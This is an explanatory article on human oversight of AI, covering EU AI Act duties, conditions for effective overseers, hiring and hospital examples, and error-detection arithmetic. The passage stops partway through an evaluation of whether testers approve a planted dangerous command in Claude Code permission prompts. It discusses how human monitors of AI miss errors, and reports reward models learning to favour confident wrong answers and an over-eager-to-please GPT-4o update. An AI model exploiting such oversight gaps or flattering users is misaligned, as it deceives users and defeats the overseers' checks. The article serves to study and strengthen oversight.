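# Human oversight of AI systems through design, deployment and maintenance, and what makes it hard

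## What human oversight over a system's life means and who requires it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of assigning people, called overseers, to watch an AI system and step in when it may cause harm. Some overseers check single outputs, such as one diagnosis or one loan decision, while others follow the system's overall behaviour over months. Their work can cover the system's whole life cycle, from design and training through testing, deployment and maintenance to withdrawal. The provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it, usually divide the work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

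Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people supervise aircraft, nuclear plants and production lines. Ideas about human oversight also came from arms control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36; a year later it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu take the phrase to mean that people understand how a system reaches its decisions, that they can intervene, and that responsibility for the results leads back to a person. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems in sensitive uses.

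### The working definition

Human oversight became a duty before researchers had agreed on what overseers should do. In mid-2025, specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on an answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the result. Its working definition of human oversight is a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system performs or assists a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law give them reason to. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

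"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A doctor who happens to notice that a machine is wrong is not yet an overseer in this sense. The word "sufficiently" reflects the fact that overseers cannot deal with every risk, which is why Gaube and colleagues regard oversight as one safeguard within a larger system of risk management.

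Monitoring means comparing outputs, or the system's aggregate behaviour, with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. It can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. Gaube and colleagues treat the task as one of signal detection, in which a person looks for a few real warnings among many harmless cues. In these terms, the detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the checker catches, and a false alarm is a correct output that the checker flags as wrong. If an AI system misreads 50 of 1,000 scans and a checker catches 40 of those errors, the detection rate is 80 per cent. If the checker also rejects 30 of the 950 correct readings, there are 30 false alarms. Neither figure means much without the other, since a checker who rejected every reading would catch all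 50 errors but also raise 950 false alarms.

Intervention can mean correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case to a senior colleague, or retraining and redesigning the system. The overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some action must still be possible when the problem becomes apparent. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to intervene, it creates an illusion of control, and the overseer may become the scapegoat for a designer's mistake.

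Because the definition includes reduced harm, assigning someone to oversee a system is not enough to meet it. At the least, overseers can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which Gaube and colleagues call handover. Error detection is harder because overseers have to notice mistakes while the system seems to be working. Synergy is the most demanding, since people must override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone reliably enough that they and the system do better together than either would alone. Even a trained and diligent overseer may achieve none of this. Overseers can also make results worse by overriding correct outputs or adding their own biases, so anyone judging an oversight arrangement has to compare its outcomes with those likely without it.

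### Three layers around one hospital tool

Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that checks CT scans of the head (X-ray cross-sections) for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score for haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians then look at the images and decide on treatment, often in a hurry. A missed or late diagnosis harms the patient, and a false positive can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

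Real-time oversight means checking outputs as they appear. For example, a radiologist who spots an error in an AI tool's report on a patient corrects it before anyone acts on it. The radiologist is both a user and an overseer of the tool, which the framework allows because it defines roles without specifying how many people fill them.

Systemic oversight means using a system's record over time to correct it. A clinical safety officer reviews the tool's false positives and false negatives over days or weeks, looking for patterns that no single scan would reveal. One such pattern is drift, a change in a system's accuracy or behaviour after release because the world, its data or the model changed. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the images may look slightly different and the tool may misread more of them, even though its software is the same. The hospital can limit the tool to certain groups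 of patients, or suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor, whose developers can retrain it.

Compliance oversight means enforcing rules on the system. In the hospital, a compliance officer who learns from patient reports that the tool is breaching a regulation or contract can order the retraining that others have only recommended.

Overseers at each layer repeat the same steps: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects. The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who overrides the same kind of output for the fifth time in a week cannot repair the tool, but can report the pattern to someone who can. A hospital needs both real-time checks and statistics, because with real-time checks alone it will keep correcting the same error indefinitely, and with statistics alone it will learn of a fault only after the fault has affected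 patients.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often use a different set of terms, which describe how closely a person is involved in each decision. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out the three usual ones. The non-binding guidelines followed a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments.

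With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. In practice, a person usually approves each output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs every report. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. The group also used this term for intervention during the system's design. A hospital might let the head-scan tool move suspected bleeds to the top of the reading queue without asking anyone, if a clinician watches the queue and can switch the function off. A human in command oversees the system as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether to use it at all, when, and for which patients.

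Having a person "in the loop" may not be the strongest of these arrangements, though people sometimes assume it is. Someone who approves 400 outputs a day may examine none of them properly, whereas a person "in command" who withdraws a bad tool protects every later patient. The terms describe a person's role, not whether that person reduces harm.

### Neural networks, agents and automation bias

Liu and Xu describe industrial robots and early control systems whose logic engineers wrote in advance and could read and alter, so an overseer could, in principle, look up the rules. Many current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules in that way. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. To train a network to find bleeding,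 developers give it scans that radiologists have labelled. After each batch of scans, a procedure changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The finished network may contain millions or billions of weights, hardly any of which correspond to a reason a doctor would recognise. Such a system is opaque, meaning its inner workings do not show people why it gave an output.

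An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as files, browsers or code. Many agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text. An agent that arranges follow-up appointments might read a hospital's calendar, write to patients and change bookings. A mistake in an early step can affect later ones before anyone checks. Several agents that exchange messages or act on the same environment form a multi-agent system. Gaube and colleagues note that such interacting components can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, so checking each agent separately may not be enough.

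Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A radiologist who reads that a tool puts the probability of haemorrhage at 2 per cent may examine the image less carefully. This need not be laziness. It is reasonable to trust a tool that was right in the last 200 cases, but that trust is also how rare errors get missed.

### Why oversight at every stage

Many mistakes are easier to prevent before release than to repair afterwards. Suppose a developer trains the head-scan tool only on images from one make of scanner. During design, the developer can fix this by adding images from other machines. Once thirty hospitals use the tool, the provider has to collect those images, retrain the network, test it and distribute it again, and each hospital has to reconsider the reports it has already issued.

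Early checks cannot find every problem. Test data reflect the world at the time they were collected, and drift by definition begins after release. *Recital 155* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, similarly justifies monitoring after sale by saying that providers can use experience to improve their designs, correct faults in good time, and address the risks of systems that keep learning in use.

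Human oversight is also needed so that someone answers for decisions. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that an AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot hold it liable. Oversight connects the system's outputs to people who can be held liable. The paper also gives empathy as a reason for oversight. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student has an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings who need care, and can then extend a deadline when a rigid standard would not allow it.

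Corrêa and colleagues also make the familiar argument that overseers catch errors and bias, and they note the objections that overseers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge a recommendation. That argument depends on evidence about what overseers actually catch. If a system becomes much more accurate than its overseers, the case for having them approve each output weakens, while the arguments from responsibility and empathy are largely unaffected. But the argument from responsibility requires that the named person had a real chance to prevent the harm and knew that the task was theirs. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

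### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their use in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a toy. A program that ranks job applicants is a stand-alone system, while a head-scan tool would normally fall under the rules for medical devices.

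*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is the central provision for design and testing. It requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life cycle and keep it up to date. They must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then put controls on the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before release, they must test the AI system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance.

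Oversight comes in for the risks that persist after all this. Under *Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

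- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Act requires providers only to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and a person can be aware of it and still give in to it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

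Deployers also have duties once a system is in use. *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, obliges them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Deployers can largely decide how to organise oversight, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no provisions on that organisation or on how long oversight must last. The International Organization for Standardization may provide some guidance, as in 2025 it was preparing guidelines on human oversight across the life cycle, numbered ISO/IEC 42105.

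For maintenance, *Article 72*, in the amended version published by the European Commission, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems, so the Act addresses some of the problems of multi-agent systems, though only in one sentence. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

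As of December 2026, few of these duties are binding. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date could raise costs significantly. The monitoring duty in Article 72 was not postponed, but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk were, so the duty probably applies to few systems before the later dates. For machinery, the Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

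Systems already on the market also get a grace period. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design, at which point the full duties apply. This spares providers from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to release early and then avoid changing the design, even though the law elsewhere expects them to improve their systems from experience.

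Sceptics doubt that any timetable would be long enough. They argue that human oversight is too expensive to do properly, or that people cannot oversee neural networks or groups of interacting AI agents at all. The second argument is close to a question that Andreas Holzinger and colleagues have asked in print.

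## Designing a system so that people can oversee it

Before anyone uses a system, its designers have already determined much of what an overseer can do. A clinical safety officer can suspend the head-scan tool only if its developers built in a way to suspend it, and will see the need only if someone has arranged to send the officer the error figures. Oversight may therefore fail because of poor design rather than the limits of human ability, and anyone assessing the claim that people cannot oversee AI has to distinguish these causes.

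### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that people can reliably reduce a risk only when some action would avert it, they know which action to take and when, they can carry it out, and they want to.

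Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a program's ranking of applicants. Someone who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does someone whose stop button is broken. A real case of oversight without causal power appears in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied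 the algorithm.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. An overseer who has a working stop button, but whose screen shows only whether the system is running, has causal power but no way of knowing when to use it. Overseers don't need complete knowledge, only enough to recognise the risk and choose a suitable response.

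Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. So little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, so the design fails even if the screens and controls are excellent.

Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how an employer can undermine these intentions. The system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power and understanding to override them, but performance targets rewarded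 volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Their argument is conceptual and leaves open how much of each condition is enough in a given job, but it is still useful for interpreting the law. Article 14 of the AI Act covers causal power through the override and the stop button, and epistemic access through the duty to make outputs interpretable, but it barely addresses intentions.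 Sterz and colleagues also note that the article's list of what overseers must be able to do omits understanding the system's input. That omission would matter in the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues use as an example, where the problem starts with bad sound recordings.

### Six decisions in one hiring system

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template that designers, deployers or auditors can fill in. It has one part for the task (its goals and risks, the AI system, the people using it and their organisation), one for the overseers and their tools, and one for the steps of monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers. Another, which the developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring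 manager uses the ratings to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview.

Designers have to begin with the harm that oversight should prevent, because the rest of the design depends on it. Here the harm is discrimination, in which the system rates some applicants below their real suitability. Gaube and colleagues describe one way this happens. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language is not English, and the faulty transcript lowers the rating. A harm described in this much detail can be measured. The outcomes listed for the task, which are the time it takes to hire someone and the later job performance of those hired, would not reveal it, because applicants whom the firm wrongly rejected never produce any job performance. To find them, the firm would need something like a second, human assessment of a sample of rejected applicants.

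In the example, a hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician follows the system's overall performance, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. The hiring manager also uses the system and answers to a group leader for finishing quickly. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of double role. A manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness if that means inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

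The designers next decide what each overseer will see. The hiring manager has a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio, while the technician has a dashboard of performance and fairness measures. The manager's tool would not detect any prejudice that the rating module had picked up from the 1,000 earlier applicants, because the transcript could be perfect even if the rating was biased. Only a comparison between groups of applicants could expose the prejudice, and the technician is the one who can make it. The order of information also matters. A manager who sees a rating of 35 per cent before watching the video may look for reasons to agree with it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could form their own view before seeing the system's output.

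An interface can also mislead people about what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found frustrating and inefficient. One participant said the format of the answers led to a return to old grading habits. When the participants designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, and all four added ways to group or sort the tests so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones. The study was small and did not measure whether the new designs catch more errors.

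The hiring manager can ignore a rating and assess the applicant independently, but only the technician and the compliance officers can switch the rating module off. The example includes no step for undoing harm. If the technician switches the module off on Thursday, the applicants the firm rejected on Monday stay rejected unless someone has kept their recordings and reopens their cases.

Designers must also decide how much time overseers have for each check. Gaube and colleagues list the large number of applicants and the limited time for checking as reasons why a fault might go unnoticed. If 300 people each record ten minutes of video, watching them all takes 50 hours, and no manager who must hire quickly will do that. The designers can then either reduce the number of cases the manager must check, for example by sending only those with a bad transcript, or accept that the manager will mostly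 rely on the ratings. Where a system acts by itself, too little time can even remove the overseer's causal power, because nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second.

The last decision is whom overseers report to. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility in this example. They wrote of two overseers, although the completed form lists three oversight roles. The people in these roles report problems to one another, and each decides on interventions at their own discretion. Suppose the technician notices that ratings for one group of applicants are falling and sends out a warning. The hiring manager assumes the technician will stop the module, the technician thinks fairness is a question for compliance, and the compliance officer waits for more data. The module keeps running even though all three have done what the form asks. Gaube and colleagues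 conclude that the roles need clearer definitions. A firm could, for instance, name one person who must decide within two working days of a warning whether to stop the module.

Teams of co-authors also applied the template to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Because they completed the forms themselves, the exercise shows that the template can reveal hidden gaps, but not that organisations using it cause less harm.

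### Human judgement during training

People shape a system's behaviour before there is anything to monitor. If past recruiters underrated applicants with foreign accents, a rating module trained on their decisions would learn to do the same. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed while checking a report affects one patient, but a team that mislabels one kind of bleed in the training data may affect every patient whose scan the finished tool reads. Sterz and colleagues distinguish engineering decisions from oversight, while other researchers speak of "anticipatory" oversight when people set limits on a system before it runs.

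For language models, developers often collect comparisons instead of labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they do this because nobody can easily write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters first choose between pairs of answers. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

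The reward model usually predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores it gives the two answers. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. So if raters prefer confident wrong answers to cautious right ones in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answers about one point higher, and the developers will then train the language model to produce more of them.

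Raters may well have such preferences. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people comparing answers often choose a confident but slightly wrong one over an accurate one that admits doubt, because the confident answer seems more complete. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that raters who cannot fully follow an answer may mark it down when it is correct, or reward it when it is wrong but looks convincing. Of the four conditions, these raters lack epistemic access. They can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but they cannot tell which changes would be improvements. Supervising a model more capable than its supervisors is a general problem that researchers call scalable oversight. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please its users.

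People who give feedback also need to know what happened to it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI learning assistant in a university statistics course with 159 student users. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments made any difference, as the comments fed into only one update of the model during the study. A new filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples with colleagues gave them a sense of community, but they remained unsure of their influence. The researchers concluded that a better interface cannot make up for a missing link between the overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour.

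### Why organisations neglect this stage

Organisations often leave these decisions until after the purchase, even though none is especially hard to understand. This is partly because one organisation has the relevant knowledge and another has the power to act on it. The company that builds a hiring system does not know how many applications a particular manager will face, how good the applicants' microphones are or what accents they have. The employer knows all this but cannot retrain the model.

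The gap widens when the provider has built on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this arrangement with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In their scenario, a general-purpose model from an outside supplier reads CVs, scores applicants and helps to produce a shortlist. Under the AI Act, the firm that builds the hiring system must show that it complies, but the technical information it needs may be a trade secret of the model's maker. Even an openly available model may be too opaque to provide that information. The employer then receives a system whose weaknesses its provider does not fully know, so there would be little to write under "known limitations or failure modes" in the template of Gaube and colleagues.

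Deployers must by law assign competent overseers, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that they need not adopt the particular oversight measures that the provider specifies. Deployers also run a legal risk if they try to repair a system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties, so a hospital may reasonably prefer to leave a flawed tool as it is.

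Victims of bad oversight will not find it much easier to sue. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving facts about AI. The main high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so until then contracts will determine, if anything does, whether a human fallback is real. A careful buyer can demand in the contract error rates for different groups of people, access to logs and the right to suspend the system without a penalty.

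Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the machine's suggestion, but also makes them like the system less. Buyers usually want automation because it is fast, and some of them, as Gaube and colleagues observe, set productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. A vendor whose diagnostic tool waits for the doctor's own opinion may therefore lose sales to vendors whose tools show the answer at once, while most of the benefit of waiting goes to patients who will never know about it.

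### The moral crumple zone

When an organisation appoints an overseer but skips the design work, that person may end up with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

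An Observer column on Elish's work, *Moral crumple zones*, puts the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver of an Uber car in this position. The EDPS gives details of both cases. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice interrupted the airspeed readings and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who had not been adequately trained to handle such a failure manually, did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was paying attention.

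The four conditions help to divide the blame in such cases. The pilots had working controls but did not understand their situation, and nobody had prepared them for it. The Uber driver's case is harder because she could have braked and chose to watch the programme, but her employer had also given her a job with almost nothing to do for long periods. Sterz and colleagues use a similar example to illustrate a lack of self-control. Elish's idea implies that investigators should ask who could have changed the conditions, as the EDPS also recommends, though it does not excuse every overseer who makes a mistake. If a controller misses a critical alert because there were more alerts than anyone could manage, investigators should ask why the system produced so many before they ask why the controller failed to respond.

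### Checking the overseers

Overseers are fallible too, so someone has to check whether their oversight helps. The EDPS proposes regular external audits that cover the people as well as the technology. Auditors can examine, for example, how often overseers agree with the system. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That rate is a reason to investigate further, but auditors also need to know how the cases turned out before they can judge the officers' decisions. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the officers might be overriding exactly the cases it gets wrong, or they might be approving nearly everything and overriding a few cases at random.

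Several of the other measures in the paper concern the overseer's working day:

- Training should include real examples of the system's failures, because direct experience of errors can reduce automation bias.
- Organisations should allow more time for judgements than for simple checks. Confirming that a photo shows a driver is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.
- A second person can review important decisions. If the two work one after the other, the second can reflect on the first one's reasons. If they work separately, neither can influence the other.
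- Short tests during the shift can keep people alert. Software at security checkpoints inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether he or she found them.

Because the organisation knows where the fictional threats are, it can also calculate each screener's detection rate, at least for threats of the kind it inserts.

When people can't check every decision, they can review a sample. The EDPS recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and samples that represent different groups of people. Sampling usually finds an error only after the decision has taken effect, and it doesn't directly help people whose cases aren't in the sample. This is one reason to give the people affected a way to complain or appeal. They may also know about problems that a reviewer can't see. For example, a rejected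 job applicant may know that the interview recording was full of noise, while the hiring manager sees only a low rating.

The paper also presents a more general plan by Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote the framework by Gaube and colleagues. Laux starts from the idea in democratic theory that citizens can trust a government more readily when its institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and divided powers are there in case officials turn out to be incompetent or corrupt. Applied to AI, "institutionalised distrust" means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong, biased or too close to the company they are checking.

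Laux derives six principles from this. An organisation should justify in writing why it needs the system and what it expects from it. Auditors and review panels should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not grow attached to the companies they examine. Several people should share important oversight decisions, and each oversight body should have a narrow mandate so that none gains too much power. People harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it in court. Finally, organisations should disclose how their oversight works, including whether it relies on AI and how well the overseers performed in tests.

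The principles can conflict. Auditors who have to leave after two years take much of their knowledge of the system with them, so rotation may reduce competence. Shared decisions help less if everyone involved has absorbed the same habits, and the EDPS notes research suggesting that the whole approach may fail in an organisation whose unwritten norms are biased. Some systems should not be used at all, however carefully people check them. The EDPS gives the example of emotion recognition in recruitment, which it says organisations should reject outright instead of hiring people to correct it.

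## Whether people catch errors while the system runs

Overseers may miss most of an AI system's errors even when a hospital gives them clear screens, a working off switch and the authority to use it. How many errors they catch depends partly on when they look. They can approve every output before it takes effect, watch the system and interrupt it, or check a sample of its outputs afterwards.

### Approving, watching and sampling

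Approval can in principle stop any harmful output in time, but the system has to wait for a person. A radiologist who spends thirty seconds on each of 10,000 head-scan reports needs about 83 hours. A hospital can spread that over months, but a bank that screens card payments for fraud has to approve or decline each one while the customer waits. Approval therefore makes most sense for outputs that are few, serious and hard to undo, such as a recommendation to operate.

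Watching lets the system work at its own speed, so it protects people only if the overseer can notice a problem and react before harm is done. A clinician may have several minutes to correct the head-scan tool when it wrongly moves a patient down the reading queue, while the safety driver of a test car may have two seconds to react. It is also hard to keep watching when nothing happens for hours, as with the self-driving fleet that Sterz and colleagues imagine.

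Checking a sample of outputs afterwards doesn't slow the system and gives reviewers time to think, but by then the outputs have taken effect. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers examine 500 at random with enough time to judge each one correctly, they will find about five errors. Fixing those leaves most of the errors in place, but the sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If the rate tripled, reviewers would find about fifteen. Sampling suits outputs where a single error does little harm or can be reversed, such as appointment reminders.

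*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) similarly distinguishes "first-degree" overseers, who can still change a decision, from "second-degree" overseers, who can only correct it later. One system may need both. The agent that arranges hospital appointments could read calendars with only an occasional check, move a booking while a receptionist watches, and ask for approval before cancelling a whole clinic.

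Perhaps a person also shouldn't be able to intervene in every case. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let the flight system override the pilot's input to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the automation. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to discourage overseers from interfering where this would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. Article 14 as adopted has no such exception, so it is up to overseers and their employers to avoid reversing correct outputs.

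### The arithmetic of rare errors

The share of an overseer's flags that point to real errors depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1 per cent are wrong. An overseer checks them all, catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct outputs. The overseer therefore flags 50 wrong outputs and 495 correct ones, and misses the other 50 errors. Only about 9 per cent of the 545 flags point to real errors.

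This overseer judged 95 per cent of the correct outputs correctly but still raised many false alarms, because there were 99 correct outputs for every wrong one.

Whether the flags help depends on what happens next. If a senior colleague examines the flagged cases more thoroughly, they have 545 to check instead of 10,000 and can correct half of the errors. But if the outputs are yes-or-no answers and the overseer overrides every flagged output, each false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. The total then rises from the system's original 100 errors to 545, made up of 50 that the overseer missed and 495 new errors.

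The same overseer would improve the results of a system that made more errors. In the table, the detection rate stays at 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and only the system's error rate changes.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors without checking | Errors the overseer corrects | Right answers the overseer spoils | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
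| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 475 | 725 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |

Overriding every flagged output reduces the number of errors only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and people detect half of them, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.5 per cent, or one false alarm in 200 correct outputs.

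Counting errors treats them as equally bad, which they often aren't. In the 1 per cent case, the overseer spoils 9.9 right answers for each error corrected, so overriding is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 9.9 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. A missed haemorrhage may well be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan. It is much less obvious how the harm of wrongly rejecting a loan compares with that of wrongly granting one.

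Telling the overseer to be stricter is a poor remedy. Psychologists who study signal detection separate a person's sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the criterion, meaning how suspicious an output must look before the person flags it. In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width, further along, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks:

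d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For detection of 50 per cent and false alarms of 5 per cent, d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or 1.64. Suppose a manager demands that the overseer catch 90 per cent of the errors. If only the criterion changes, z(false-alarm rate) becomes 1.28 − 1.64 = −0.36, a false-alarm rate of about 36 per cent. The overseer would have to flag more than 3,500 correct outputs to catch 90 wrong ones. Raising the detection rate without so many false alarms takes higher sensitivity, which requires better information, more time, more skill or an easier task.

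In practice, though, overseers usually face pressure to flag less often. When nine flags in ten are false, an overseer will often see ten false flags in a row, and will reasonably want more evidence before raising the next one. The detection rate then falls, even though the overseer's eyesight and training have not changed.

### One planted command per person

An organisation can only calculate a detection rate if it knows which outputs were wrong, and for most systems nobody does. One solution is to plant errors, as the AI company Anthropic did with its software-writing agent, Claude Code, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code keeps a human in the loop by asking the user's permission before it runs a command on their computer. Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated check could replace these permission prompts. It was testing its own product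 and had a commercial interest in the answer.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

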